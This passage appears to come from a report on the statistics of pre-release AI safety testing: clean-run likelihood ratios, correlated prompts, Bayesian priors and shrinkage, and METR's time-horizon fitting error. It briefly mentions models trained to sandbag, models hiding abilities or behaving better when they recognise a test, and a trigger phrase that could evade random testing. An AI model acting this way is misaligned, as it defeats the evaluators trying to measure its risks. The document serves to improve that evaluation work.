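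Testing for the absence of a problem can require many samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a plan to search about 700,000 samples for new types of problem, allowing for up to ten such types, each with a 0.5% chance of error. A type with a true rate of 0.00286%, about one in 35,000, would occur 20 times on average in that many samples, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the search finds no type with ten or more occurrences, the researchers can conclude that none exceeds that rate. But this assumes that the search never misses a type that occurs ten times or more, and adding samples cannot make up for a search that does.

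### How far a clean run moves the odds

Neither the bound nor the test for absence considers what an acceptable model would have done. Kaur includes it by comparing two hypotheses. Let q1 be the probability that a single trial brings out harm if the model is dangerous, and q0 the same probability if the model is acceptable. An acceptable model may still misbehave occasionally, and a grader may raise false alarms, so q0 need not be zero. One clean trial has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q1) / (1 − q0). Since the probabilities of independent trials multiply, n clean trials give:

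**likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n**

The campaign that lowered the 20% estimate to 9% is the case in which q1 is 60%, q0 is zero and n is 1.

For a fixed set of prompts, q1 and q0 are the rates at which dangerous and acceptable models, respectively, produce harmful answers. Kaur mostly takes the acceptable rate to be half the dangerous one, because 50% is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean answers give a ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that estimate only to 16%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean answers give a ratio of 0.07, and the estimate falls to about 2%.

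The table shows how many independent prompts Kaur's formulas require, all with clean answers. The second column translates each result into the 20% example.

| What the clean run achieves | A 20% estimate falls to | Dangerous rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the odds of danger by 2 | 11% | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Divides them by 10 | 2.4% | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divides them by 100 | 0.25% | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
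| Would happen by luck to under 5% of dangerous models | about 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The last row, the familiar 95% standard, is weaker evidence than it sounds. At a dangerous rate of 1%, 5% of dangerous models and 22% of acceptable models would get through 299 prompts cleanly. A clean run is therefore only about four and a half times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

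Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts, and this holds beyond Kaur's method. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, prove that for a wide class of priors, an estimate of a rare rate becomes reliable once the expected number of events passes a fixed level that depends on the prior. They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. With 520 prompts and a rate of 0.01%, the expected number of events is 0.05.

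Kaur assumes that nobody could realistically run more than 100,000 prompts. Even a clean run of that size cannot halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that the rates for help with biological or chemical weapons are this low, because nobody has measured them well. If they are, developers gain little by building larger sets of prompts.

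Showing that one version of a model is safer than another is even harder. Kaur calculates that each version must answer about 3,700 prompts for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

### What one harmful answer adds

Suppose exactly one of the 520 prompts brings out a harmful answer. A model with the higher rate is twice as likely to give such an answer, so that answer alone doubles the odds of danger. But the 519 clean answers lower the odds almost as much as a fully clean run would. The net effect depends on how common the evaluator expected harmful answers to be.

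| Dangerous rate (acceptable rate is half) | A 20% estimate after 520 clean answers | After one harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.27% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 19.6% | 33% |

In the top row, finding only one harmful answer lowers the risk estimate, because a dangerous model would have given about five and an acceptable model two or three. At a rate of 0.27%, finding one does not change the estimate. At the two lowest rates, it raises the estimate by more than finding none would have lowered it.

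A clean run and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence when they shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. Kaur calls the rate of harmful answers at which this happens the crossing rate. For 520 prompts it is about 0.13%, or one in 750. Below that rate, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean run, and above it the clean run is stronger. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

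All of this concerns how often the model produces the harmful answer. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can produce it at all, the 519 clean answers hardly matter, because an incapable model should never produce it and could only appear to through a mistake. If testers reproduce the answer, and their procedure has a probability ε of wrongly confirming one, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at 1/ε. With ε at 1%, the ratio is 100, which would raise a 20% estimate to 96%. A single answer can therefore nearly settle whether the model is capable while leaving the estimate of frequency unchanged. Kaur warns against comparing the 100 with the 0.77 for a clean run to argue that discoveries are always the stronger evidence, because the two ratios apply to different claims.

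*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as conclusive proof that the model has the capability. That is reasonable when anyone can check the result, as with a working cyberattack. But for laboratory protocols, evaluators may have little idea how often their graders mark a flawed protocol as correct.

A medical case shows how much an uncertain false-positive rate can matter. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a screening test for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The first positive result, after 13,000 negatives, was for Smith's daughter. If the test never gave false positives, she certainly had the disorder. If its false-positive rate was 3 in 13,000, the highest the rule of three allowed, the probability that she had it was only 1.7%. Follow-up tests showed that she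 was healthy.

With a prior of 20% instead of one in 250,000, the same positive result would have been almost conclusive even at the highest false-positive rate. But few graders of AI output have a record of 13,000 cases. Suppose a grader has checked 30 harmless protocols without a false alarm, and the red team then reports a dangerous one. If the false-alarm rate is 9.5%, the upper bound for that record, the campaign that detects 60% of capable models raises the 20% estimate only to 61%. An evaluator might choose 9.5% to be cautious, but assuming more false alarms makes the model seem safer. Winkler and colleagues make the same point about the screening test and advise against using a worst-case bound as an estimate in further calculations.

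### Why discrimination matters more than the number of prompts

In Kaur's formula, n is only an exponent, so if q1 and q0 are equal, the ratio is 1 however large n becomes. If they are far apart, one trial can be enough to move the estimate substantially. Kaur's example is a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11 and lowers a 20% estimate to 2.7%. A fixed set of prompts with success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower it as much. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row lower the same 20% estimate only to 3.2%. Both campaigns have the same attack success rate on dangerous models, which is the figure that red teams usually report.

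An evaluator who sees a 20% chance that the model can guide someone through making a pathogen could test it with either of two campaigns, neither of which raises false alarms. The first detects 30% of capable models, so a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers the estimate to about 15%. The second detects 90%, so a null result has a ratio of 0.1 and lowers the estimate to about 2.4%. It would take seven independent runs of the first campaign, all with null results, to lower the estimate at least as far as one null result from the second.

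However, it is hard to make repeats independent. The calculation assumes that each repeat has an independent 30% chance of finding the capability in any capable model. If the campaign instead works every time on 30% of capable models and never on the rest, perhaps because the testers lack a tool that the others require, all seven repeats get the same result and the estimate stays at 15%.

An adaptive campaign likewise counts as one trial, because a tester who starts with a mistaken idea of how to approach the model carries it from each prompt to the next. If a hundred prompts all fail, counting them as a hundred trials gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. Counting them as one trial gives a bound of 95%, since a single failed campaign is compatible with nearly any success rate.

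One null result can still lower the estimate from 20% to 2.4% because the detection rate, q1, comes from separate runs on positive controls. Without those runs, q1 could be anything from zero to one, and a null result could leave the estimate anywhere from 20% down to zero. A handful of control runs still leaves the detection rate uncertain.

Controls can show that a procedure is much weaker than its users thought. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team trying to identify models trained to underperform misclassified all but one in the first phase.

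The evaluator also needs q0, which Kaur considers harder to measure because someone has to establish that the comparison models are acceptable. An upper limit on q0 is enough for a cautious answer, because overstating q0 makes a null result look like weaker evidence than it is.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers "the model is not capable enough" a good safety argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It expects evaluators to explain why their tests were sufficient, for example by showing how they guarded against weak elicitation. It also says confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold. Near the threshold, a model could pass only because elicitation fell modestly short.

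### Correlated prompts

Fixed sets of prompts have a milder form of the same problem. Authors often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. In the extreme case, 520 prompts come from 20 templates and each template either always works or never does. The evaluator then has only 20 trials, and if no prompt works, the upper bound is 13.9% instead of 0.57%.

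Real sets fall between the extremes. Statisticians measure the similarity within a group by the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers in the same group are no more alike than answers in different groups, and 1 if they are identical. With an average of m prompts per group, the effective sample size is:

**effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

By this formula, even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect if the groups are big. With 25 prompts per group, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Putting 153 into the rule of three gives a bound of about 2%. Kaur treats this substitution as only a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that lets the harm rate vary between groups, which also gives the clean run less weight.

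Researchers who have measured the correlation often find it much higher than 0.1:

| Source | What it measured | Correlation | What the data were worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* (2026) | 120 prompts, each answered 20 times | 0.26 | 2,400 answers worth about 407 independent ones |
| *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) | Questions on industrial maintenance, about 45 for each underlying rule | about 0.9 | About 130 independent questions, one fortieth of the total |
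| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) | Ten ratings of the same item by an AI model | about 0.5 to 0.9 | Between one and two independent ratings |

None of the three is about dangerous capabilities, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities also repeat prompts and use AI graders. Repeating a prompt soon stops helping, because each prompt can provide the equivalent of at most 1/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. At a correlation of 0.26, the 120 prompts in *Who Gets Named* would be equivalent to at most about 465 independent answers, even if researchers ran each prompt a million times. New prompts would add more information than further repeats.

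Further test results would add most if they came from new sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. With so few sources, the usual corrections tend to understate the uncertainty. If each category of problem has a single source, no analysis of the sample can show how much results would vary between sources.

A reported count may also use a different unit from the one that matters. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported in 2023 that its model Claude 2 gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. This implies a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per answer is the one that matters to users, and readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.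 Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI companies and found exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials in only one result. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

### From test prompts to real use

Even when trials are independent and the detection rate is known, a clean run puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test sets therefore do not represent ordinary use, and their designers wrote them to imitate attackers. It is unknown whether they resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of attacks exists.

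Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that evaluators can estimate a model's average performance without knowing how it works inside, provided they draw test items at random from the same population that the model will later face. If the model will serve several unrelated populations, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of populations. Wu and colleagues also prove that testing from the outside cannot in general guarantee that a model never fails, even for fairly simple systems, because the model's errors may all fall on a small set of inputs that the evaluators happen not to try. For example, a model that helps make a pathogen only when a request contains a particular phrase could pass any feasible number of random tests.

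Kaur assumes that trials are independent, as do Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, and both analyses give sample sizes that are too small where that assumption fails. The ICML test also needs a threshold for the tolerable rate of success at a dangerous task, which cannot be derived from statistics. Kaur's sample sizes depend on assumed harm rates, which have few published measurements to support them. Kaur is fairly confident that current test sets are adequate for harms that occur about 1% of the time and inadequate at 0.01%, but is not confident in the precise percentages. An adaptive method that found rare harms without needing ten times the trials for each tenfold drop in the rate would overturn the limits on what testing can achieve. Until someone demonstrates one, Kaur recommends that developers say openly when a harm may be too rare for null results to rule it out, and name the other evidence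 they rely on.

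## Weighting the forecast against the sample

After 30 attempts with no harmful answers, the observed rate is zero and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10%, but neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate. A forecast made before the test adds information, and the evaluator has to decide how far to adjust the observed rate toward it, which is called shrinkage.

### A forecast as imaginary trials

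Suppose the evaluator expects about 10% of attempts to succeed but is not very sure. Statisticians usually express such a belief as a beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over all possible rates. Its two parameters act like counts of earlier successes and failures, so Beta(2,18) represents about as much knowledge as 20 trials with 2 successes. Its mean is 10%, and it puts 90% of the probability between about 2% and 23%.

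To update the forecast, the evaluator adds the real counts to the imaginary ones. With no successes in 30 attempts, Beta(2,18) becomes Beta(2,48), which has a mean of 2/50, or 4%. In general:

**estimate = (n0 × forecast + successes) / (n0 + n)**

Here n is the number of real trials and n0 is the prior weight, the number of imaginary trials the forecast counts as. The estimate is a weighted average that gives the data a weight of n / (n + n0). In the example this weight is 30/50, or 0.6, so the estimate is 0.6 times the observed 0% plus 0.4 times the forecast 10%.

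The prior weight can matter more than the forecast itself. All three evaluators in the table forecast 10%.

| Prior weight | Weight on 30 real trials | Estimate after 0 successes | Estimate after 12 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 4% | 28% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 8.7% | 14% |

The formula needs the effective sample size. If the 30 prompts are so similar that they are worth only ten independent ones, a clean run lowers the 10% forecast to 6.7% instead of 4%.

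A single estimate also hides the remaining uncertainty. Beta(2,48) still leaves a 5% chance that the rate is above 9.3%, which is close to the 9.5% bound without a forecast. In this case the forecast improves the central estimate but does almost nothing to rule out the higher rates.

### Setting the prior weight from past errors

An evaluator with a record of earlier forecasts need not guess the prior weight. The reasoning is easiest to follow for benchmark scores, which average many results and so roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Let τ be the typical error of past forecasts and σ the spread of single results, both measured as standard deviations. The best weight on the data is:

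**weight on the data = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)**

This equals n / (n + n0) if n0 is σ²/τ². Large past errors therefore mean a small prior weight.

Suppose a forecast puts a model's score at 40%, and the model then passes 15 of 25 tasks, or 60%. When a model passes about half its tasks, single results have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. If past forecasts typically missed by 10 points, the forecast counts as much as (50/10)², or 25, task results, and the estimate is halfway between the two figures, at 50%. If they missed by 5 points, the forecast counts as much as 100 results and the estimate is 44%. If they missed by 20 points, it counts as much as about 6 results and the estimate is 56%.

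Before weighting the forecast, the evaluator should subtract the noise in earlier measurements from the recorded forecast errors. If forecasts missed the measured scores by 11.2 points and the measurements themselves were uncertain by 5, the forecasts' own error was about 10, since 11.2² − 5² is about 10². The evaluator should also correct any consistent bias. Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low, and raising such a forecast is better than leaving it unchanged and giving it less weight.

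A beta prior with mean m carries the weight of n0 = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1 attempts, where τ is the forecast's typical error. Beta(2,18), which has an n0 of 20, therefore suits forecasts of around 10% that typically miss by about 6.5 points. If they miss by 15 points, n0 is only 3, and 30 clean attempts lower the estimate to 0.9%.

A forecaster's past errors are a better guide to how much weight a forecast deserves than its stated confidence. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a 2026 audit of priors written by language models, cites a test in which eleven models gave 95% ranges that contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed and unbiased, even 44% would mean that they were more than three times as large as the models implied. Because a prior's weight falls with the square of the error, a forecast presented as worth 20 trials would be worth fewer than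 two.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, compared prior weights on real test results. Their program predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark after seeing at most 31 of its results. It starts from success rates on other benchmarks, for the same model where the records allow, and updates them with the formula above. They tried it on 79 combinations of system and benchmark:

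| Prior weight | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.209 |
| 32 | 0.229 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.250 |

A weight of 2 is very low. By the beta formula, it suits a forecast near 50% that is typically off by 29 percentage points. The records of other evaluations were so uninformative that starting every prediction at 50% worked just as well. In 46 of the 79 cases, the program had too few records of the same model, so it used the average for all models.

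This does not show that 2 is the right weight for a red team. Ergun and colleagues tuned their method on the same 79 combinations, and their measure of error barely changes when a prediction about a rare event is badly wrong. Predicting 3% when the true rate is 0.1% adds less than 0.001 to the squared error, although the prediction is thirty times the true rate.

Results from an earlier version of the same model can be a better guide. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated eight models answering 30 questions, each with a known chance of success. They altered each model slightly to imitate an update, then ranked the new versions using between one and sixteen old trials per question as the prior. With only a few new trials, the old results made the ranking more accurate. As new trials accumulated, the priors with the most old trials made it less accurate than using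 no old results, because they held the estimates close to the models' former abilities. Hariri and colleagues left the choice of weight to future work. An evaluator could base it on a record of how much earlier updates changed success rates.

### Partial pooling across tasks and models

An evaluator without a record of forecasts can still shrink an estimate toward results on related tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four hacking tasks and succeeds 0, 1, 2 and 5 times. Treating the tasks separately gives success rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%, each based on only ten attempts. Pooling all the attempts gives 20% for every task, which ignores any real difference in difficulty.

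Partial pooling is the compromise, and the spread of the observed rates determines how much to pool. If every task had a true rate of 20%, luck alone would give the four observed rates a standard deviation of about 13 points. The actual figure is 22 points, so the tasks probably differ, though by less than the raw rates suggest. The excess corresponds to a prior weight of about 4. Shrinking each rate toward 20% with that weight gives 5%, 13%, 20% and 42%. If the model had instead succeeded 1, 2, 2 and 3 times, the rates would have varied less than expected from luck alone, and this method would have put all four tasks at 20%.

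A hierarchical model does the same thing at several levels at once. It might group attempts by task, tasks by domain (such as biology or hacking), and domains by model, then estimate the average and the spread at each level. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software that UK AISI has published for this purpose, and recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group.

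Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with 47% accuracy and 6,768 reasoning questions with 84% accuracy. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. A hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains, with a much wider range of uncertainty because results from two domains are weak evidence about a third.

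In another example, closer to a pre-release evaluation, four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, with ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Ten attempts at a task therefore gave little more information than one, so Luettgau and colleagues used a version of their statistical model in which each task has its own success rate.

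Estimating each prompt's rate of harmful answers separately, without pooling, still requires assumptions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own beta prior and uses no data from other prompts or models. It tests sets of 15 to 100 prompts, including 100 harmful requests. Separate priors let an evaluator look for the single prompt that a model is most likely to answer, but together they can amount to a strong assumption about the average rate. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts ten times. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, puts the chance of a harmful answer at 1/12 for each prompt. The average is then 8.3%, even though the model gave no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator instead assumes that all the prompts share one rate, the same prior gives 0.1%.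 Partial pooling would give a figure between these two, depending on how much the prompts are likely to differ.

Other studies have tested hierarchical or related methods on small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of measuring uncertainty and finds that hierarchical models gave the steadiest results on a benchmark with little data. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped a model were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a common method that redraws whole groups of results at random. *HSPR* (2026) estimates a software agent's full benchmark score from 10% of the tasks, with an average error of about 1.7 points. Most of the gain came from using earlier results to choose which tasks to run. Choosing tasks uniformly raised the error to 3.1, whereas leaving out the uncertainty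 about groups raised it only to 1.8.

Results from other models can also help by showing which questions are hard. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used their success rates to place five new models among the six. The most likely position still had a probability of at least 65% with 20 questions, but less than 50% with ten or fewer. The method assumes that a single scale of ability explains all the answers, which would be a poor assumption for a generally weak model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

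Evaluators can also use estimates of this kind to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to end tests once the estimates are precise enough. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each, this removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and changed the average score by less than one point. Early stopping is riskier when a dangerous success is rare, so the software requires five times the precision if the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. The default prior also fits rare dangers poorly, because it centres a group's typical success rate on 50% and allows only about a 2.5% chance that the rate is below 5%. A red team that expects almost no successes should change this prior.

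Researchers disagree about how small a sample can be. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and notes that small samples make mixed models, which include these hierarchical models, hard to fit. NIST, the American standards agency, found in its report AI 800-3 that well-specified mixed models give similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measure uncertainty more efficiently, but depend on more assumptions. With very few results, a hierarchical model can give stable estimates mainly because its prior is strong, in which case the accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the prior.

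The coding and reasoning example from HiBayES shows how a narrow prior can distort estimates from a small sample. The prior makes it very likely that success rates in different domains vary by no more than about five points around a 50% average, but the two domains turned out to be 37 points apart. The prior hardly affected the estimates because there were thousands of answers. With ten answers in each domain, it would have made the two estimates nearly equal.

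### When related models are too different

Using earlier models' results to estimate a new model's risk makes sense if, before testing, the evaluator has no reason to expect the new model to do better or worse. Statisticians call such models exchangeable. Successive generations rarely are, because developers build each one to be more capable. Suppose three earlier models succeeded at a dangerous task 2%, 5% and 10% of the time, and the new one succeeds in 6 of 30 attempts, or 20%. If the prior counts as much as 20 attempts, shrinking toward the old average of about 6% gives an estimate of 14%, which makes the new model look safer only because its predecessors were weaker. But the rate has roughly doubled with each generation, so the trend also predicts 20%, and shrinking toward that prediction leaves the estimate at 20%.

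A change in how developers train or equip a model can also break the trend. Results from a chatbot may not predict well what the same model can do with a code editor and hours to work, and tests run with safeguards in place do not show what a model will do after someone removes them. In these cases an evaluator should give the prior little weight or use only the earlier information that still applies, such as which tasks are hardest.

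How much to borrow depends on how much models really differ, which is hard to estimate from a few of them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divides the variation in benchmark results among its sources, including the task, the model and the agent software that runs it. For GAIA, estimates of the agent software's share ranged from 2% to 47% across five statistical methods. An evaluator using the lowest estimate would pool results from different software almost completely, but would hardly pool them at all using the highest.

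Hong and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they pooled the five laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial. Their alternative models broadly agreed on the average effect of AI but differed on individual tasks, so the pooled analysis is less robust for any particular task than for the average.

Evaluators can hide the results of a model they have already tested thoroughly and check whether the results of related models predict them. Medical statisticians have also developed ways to reuse data from past studies selectively. *NP-LEAP* (2026), for example, sorts past patients by whether they resemble the current ones and borrows data only from those who do. An AI evaluator could treat past tasks in the same way, using an older model's results only on tasks where the new model behaves similarly.

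### When the forecast and the data conflict

Even a well-chosen prior can be badly wrong. With a forecast of Beta(2,18), 12 successes in 30 attempts give an estimate of 14/50, or 28%. This estimate is odd because it falls between a forecast and a result that are hard to reconcile. If the forecast was sound, the chance of 12 or more successes was only 0.7%. Such a surprise should make the evaluator doubt the forecast, but the simple formula gives the forecast a weight of 20 trials whatever the results.

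A mixture prior includes doubt about the forecast from the start. The evaluator gives an 80% chance that the forecast is sound and a 20% chance that it is worthless, in which case all rates are equally likely.

1. Find how probable the result was under each possibility. Exactly 12 successes had a probability of 0.31% if the forecast was sound and 3.2% if it was worthless.
2. Apply Bayes' rule. Multiplying by the starting chances gives 0.8 × 0.31% = 0.25% and 0.2 × 3.2% = 0.65%, so the probability that the forecast was sound falls from 80% to 28%.
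3. Average the two estimates with these new weights. The sound forecast gives 28%, as before, and the uniform prior gives 13/32, or 41%. The average is 37%.

The table compares the two priors for other results.

| Successes in 30 | Estimate with Beta(2,18) alone | Estimate with the mixture | Probability that the forecast was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 95% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| 6 | 16% | 17% | 87% |
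| 12 | 28% | 37% | 28% |
| 18 | 40% | 59% | 0.6% |

When the forecast and the data agree, using the mixture has almost no downside. As they diverge, the forecast loses its influence and the estimate ends up close to the observed rate.

This method comes from clinical trials, where researchers often want to use data from control patients in earlier trials but worry that those patients differed from the current ones. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* attributes robust mixtures of this kind to Schmidli and colleagues (2014) and lists two alternatives. A power prior counts each past result as a fixed fraction of a new one, so at a fraction of 0.2, 100 past results count as much as 20 new ones. A commensurate prior gives old data more weight the more closely they agree with the new data.

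A mixture prior can also make the risk estimate too low. Suppose the forecast was 50% with a weight of 20, and the red team fails in all 30 attempts. The simple formula gives 20%. The mixture gives about 3%, because it treats the forecast as almost certainly worthless. But a surprisingly clean run might instead mean that the testers were inept or that the model hid its ability, and a mixture that allows only for a bad forecast leaves out both possibilities. When a null result conflicts with a high forecast, the evaluator should check the test on a positive control before accepting the lower estimate.

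### METR's error with slopes

A recent mistake by METR shows what happens when shrinkage has the wrong target. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a human. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The curve has two parameters, the time horizon and a slope that controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

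Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also included a penalty on the square of the slope. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a curve from following noise too closely. This one is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model is as likely to finish a twenty-hour task as a one-minute task, which nobody believed.

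The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models passed most of the available tasks, so the data constrained their curves mainly where success was well above 50%. From there, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which inflated these models' time horizons. The penalty tended to lower the time horizons of weak models. Removing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so the error had also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

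Shrinkage did improve predictions when METR pulled each model's slope toward the average for all models. On families of tasks left out of the fitting, predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. The most accurate version gave every model the same slope, because estimating separate slopes had added more noise than information.

The corrected estimates are still very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. METR thinks the choice of tasks alone could change such figures by a factor of two in either direction. In January's results, which still included the penalty, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five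 of those.

A 20% error is small beside intervals of that width, but it was systematic. Chance makes some models look too strong and others too weak, whereas the penalty raised the estimates for all the strongest models, so testing more of them would not have revealed the error. Longer tasks would have helped by showing where success actually fell to 50%.

### Whether a prior can hide bad news

Critics of these methods object that whoever chooses the prior can determine the answer. Suppose a red team gets a dangerous result in 12 of 30 attempts, and the developer replies that, based on long experience with its models, it had expected a rate of 1% and gives that expectation the weight of 200 trials. The formula, correctly applied, then produces an estimate of 6%, far below the observed rate of 40%.

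The best protection is to fix the prior before the test. The developer could file the forecast and its weight with an auditor, as annawang proposes for checkpoints, along with the past errors that justify the weight. Giving a 1% forecast the weight of 200 trials implies that similar forecasts typically miss by only 0.7 percentage points, and few developers could produce such a record. Filing early also prevents the developer from trying several priors and reporting the most convenient one, provided nobody has already probed the model informally.

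An auditor can also require a mixture prior, which assigns some probability to the forecast being worthless. If the developer had set that probability at even 20%, 12 successes in 30 would have given an estimate of 41% instead of 6%.

Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that other researchers can see a published prior and dispute it. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the real ones, to check that it does not imply something absurd. Refusing to state a prior does not make an analysis neutral. In their view, a uniform prior is often hard to defend too, since evaluators usually know something about how a model of a given family will perform.

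Publishing the prior also lets readers see how much the new data contributed. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes a medical example in which researchers analysed a new trial using data from an older one at full weight. The analysis gave a high probability to statistical models in which the treatment had an effect. But that probability had been about as high before the new data, which did not favour those models. A reader who saw only the final figure would have credited the new trial with evidence that came mainly from the old one.

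Finally, evaluators can show the result under several priors, as Ergun and colleagues did when they reran their predictions on the same data with five different starting rates. They also give a formula for comparing two priors of equal weight, in which the gap between the estimates is the gap between the forecasts multiplied by n0 / (n0 + n). The table shows a red team's results under several priors, with a weight of 20 for each forecast and 2 for the uniform prior.

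| Prior | 0 successes in 30 | 0 in 300 | 12 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic forecast, 1% | 0.4% | 0.06% | 24% |
| Original forecast, 10% | 4% | 0.6% | 28% |
| Pessimistic forecast, 40% | 16% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Uniform | 3% | 0.3% | 41% |

If the highest acceptable rate is 5%, 12 successes in 30 trials are too many under any of these priors, and 300 clean trials are enough under all of them. After 30 clean trials, only the pessimist would still object, so the evaluator should either run more trials or explain why the pessimistic forecast is unreasonable. If the highest acceptable rate is 0.1%, only the optimist would be satisfied even after 300 clean trials.

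## Why early tests tend to understate danger

A sound prior and 300 clean trials still give the wrong answer if the trials could not have exposed the danger. Statisticians separate two kinds of error. Random error comes from the luck of a limited sample, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds trials. Bias pushes every trial in the same direction, so more trials leave it unchanged. For a measured rate:

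**average squared error = bias² + (variance of a single trial / number of trials)**

Running more attempts can make an evaluator more confident in an estimate that is too low, because it doesn't correct for a weak set-up. Suppose a well-equipped user could get a model to complete a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, but the red team's weaker set-up succeeds in only 10%. If the red team sees 3 successes in 30 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 27%, which includes the true rate of 20%. If it sees 300 successes in 3,000, the interval narrows to between 8.9% and 11.1% and no longer includes the true rate.

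Pre-release tests tend to understate danger for three reasons. Testers may not elicit everything the model can do, they try far fewer prompts than users will, and the model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Elicitation and the lower bound

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better elicitation. Tests normally understate a model's abilities, because a model can fail at a task it is capable of but rarely succeeds at one beyond its ability.

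Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build a theoretical model on this asymmetry. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which any test detects success. They assume that tests above the system's true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How low depends on the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect success per unit of the scale. For the estimate to be no higher than some level y, every test between y and the true level must have missed, which gives:

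**P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−total sensitivity between y and the true level)**

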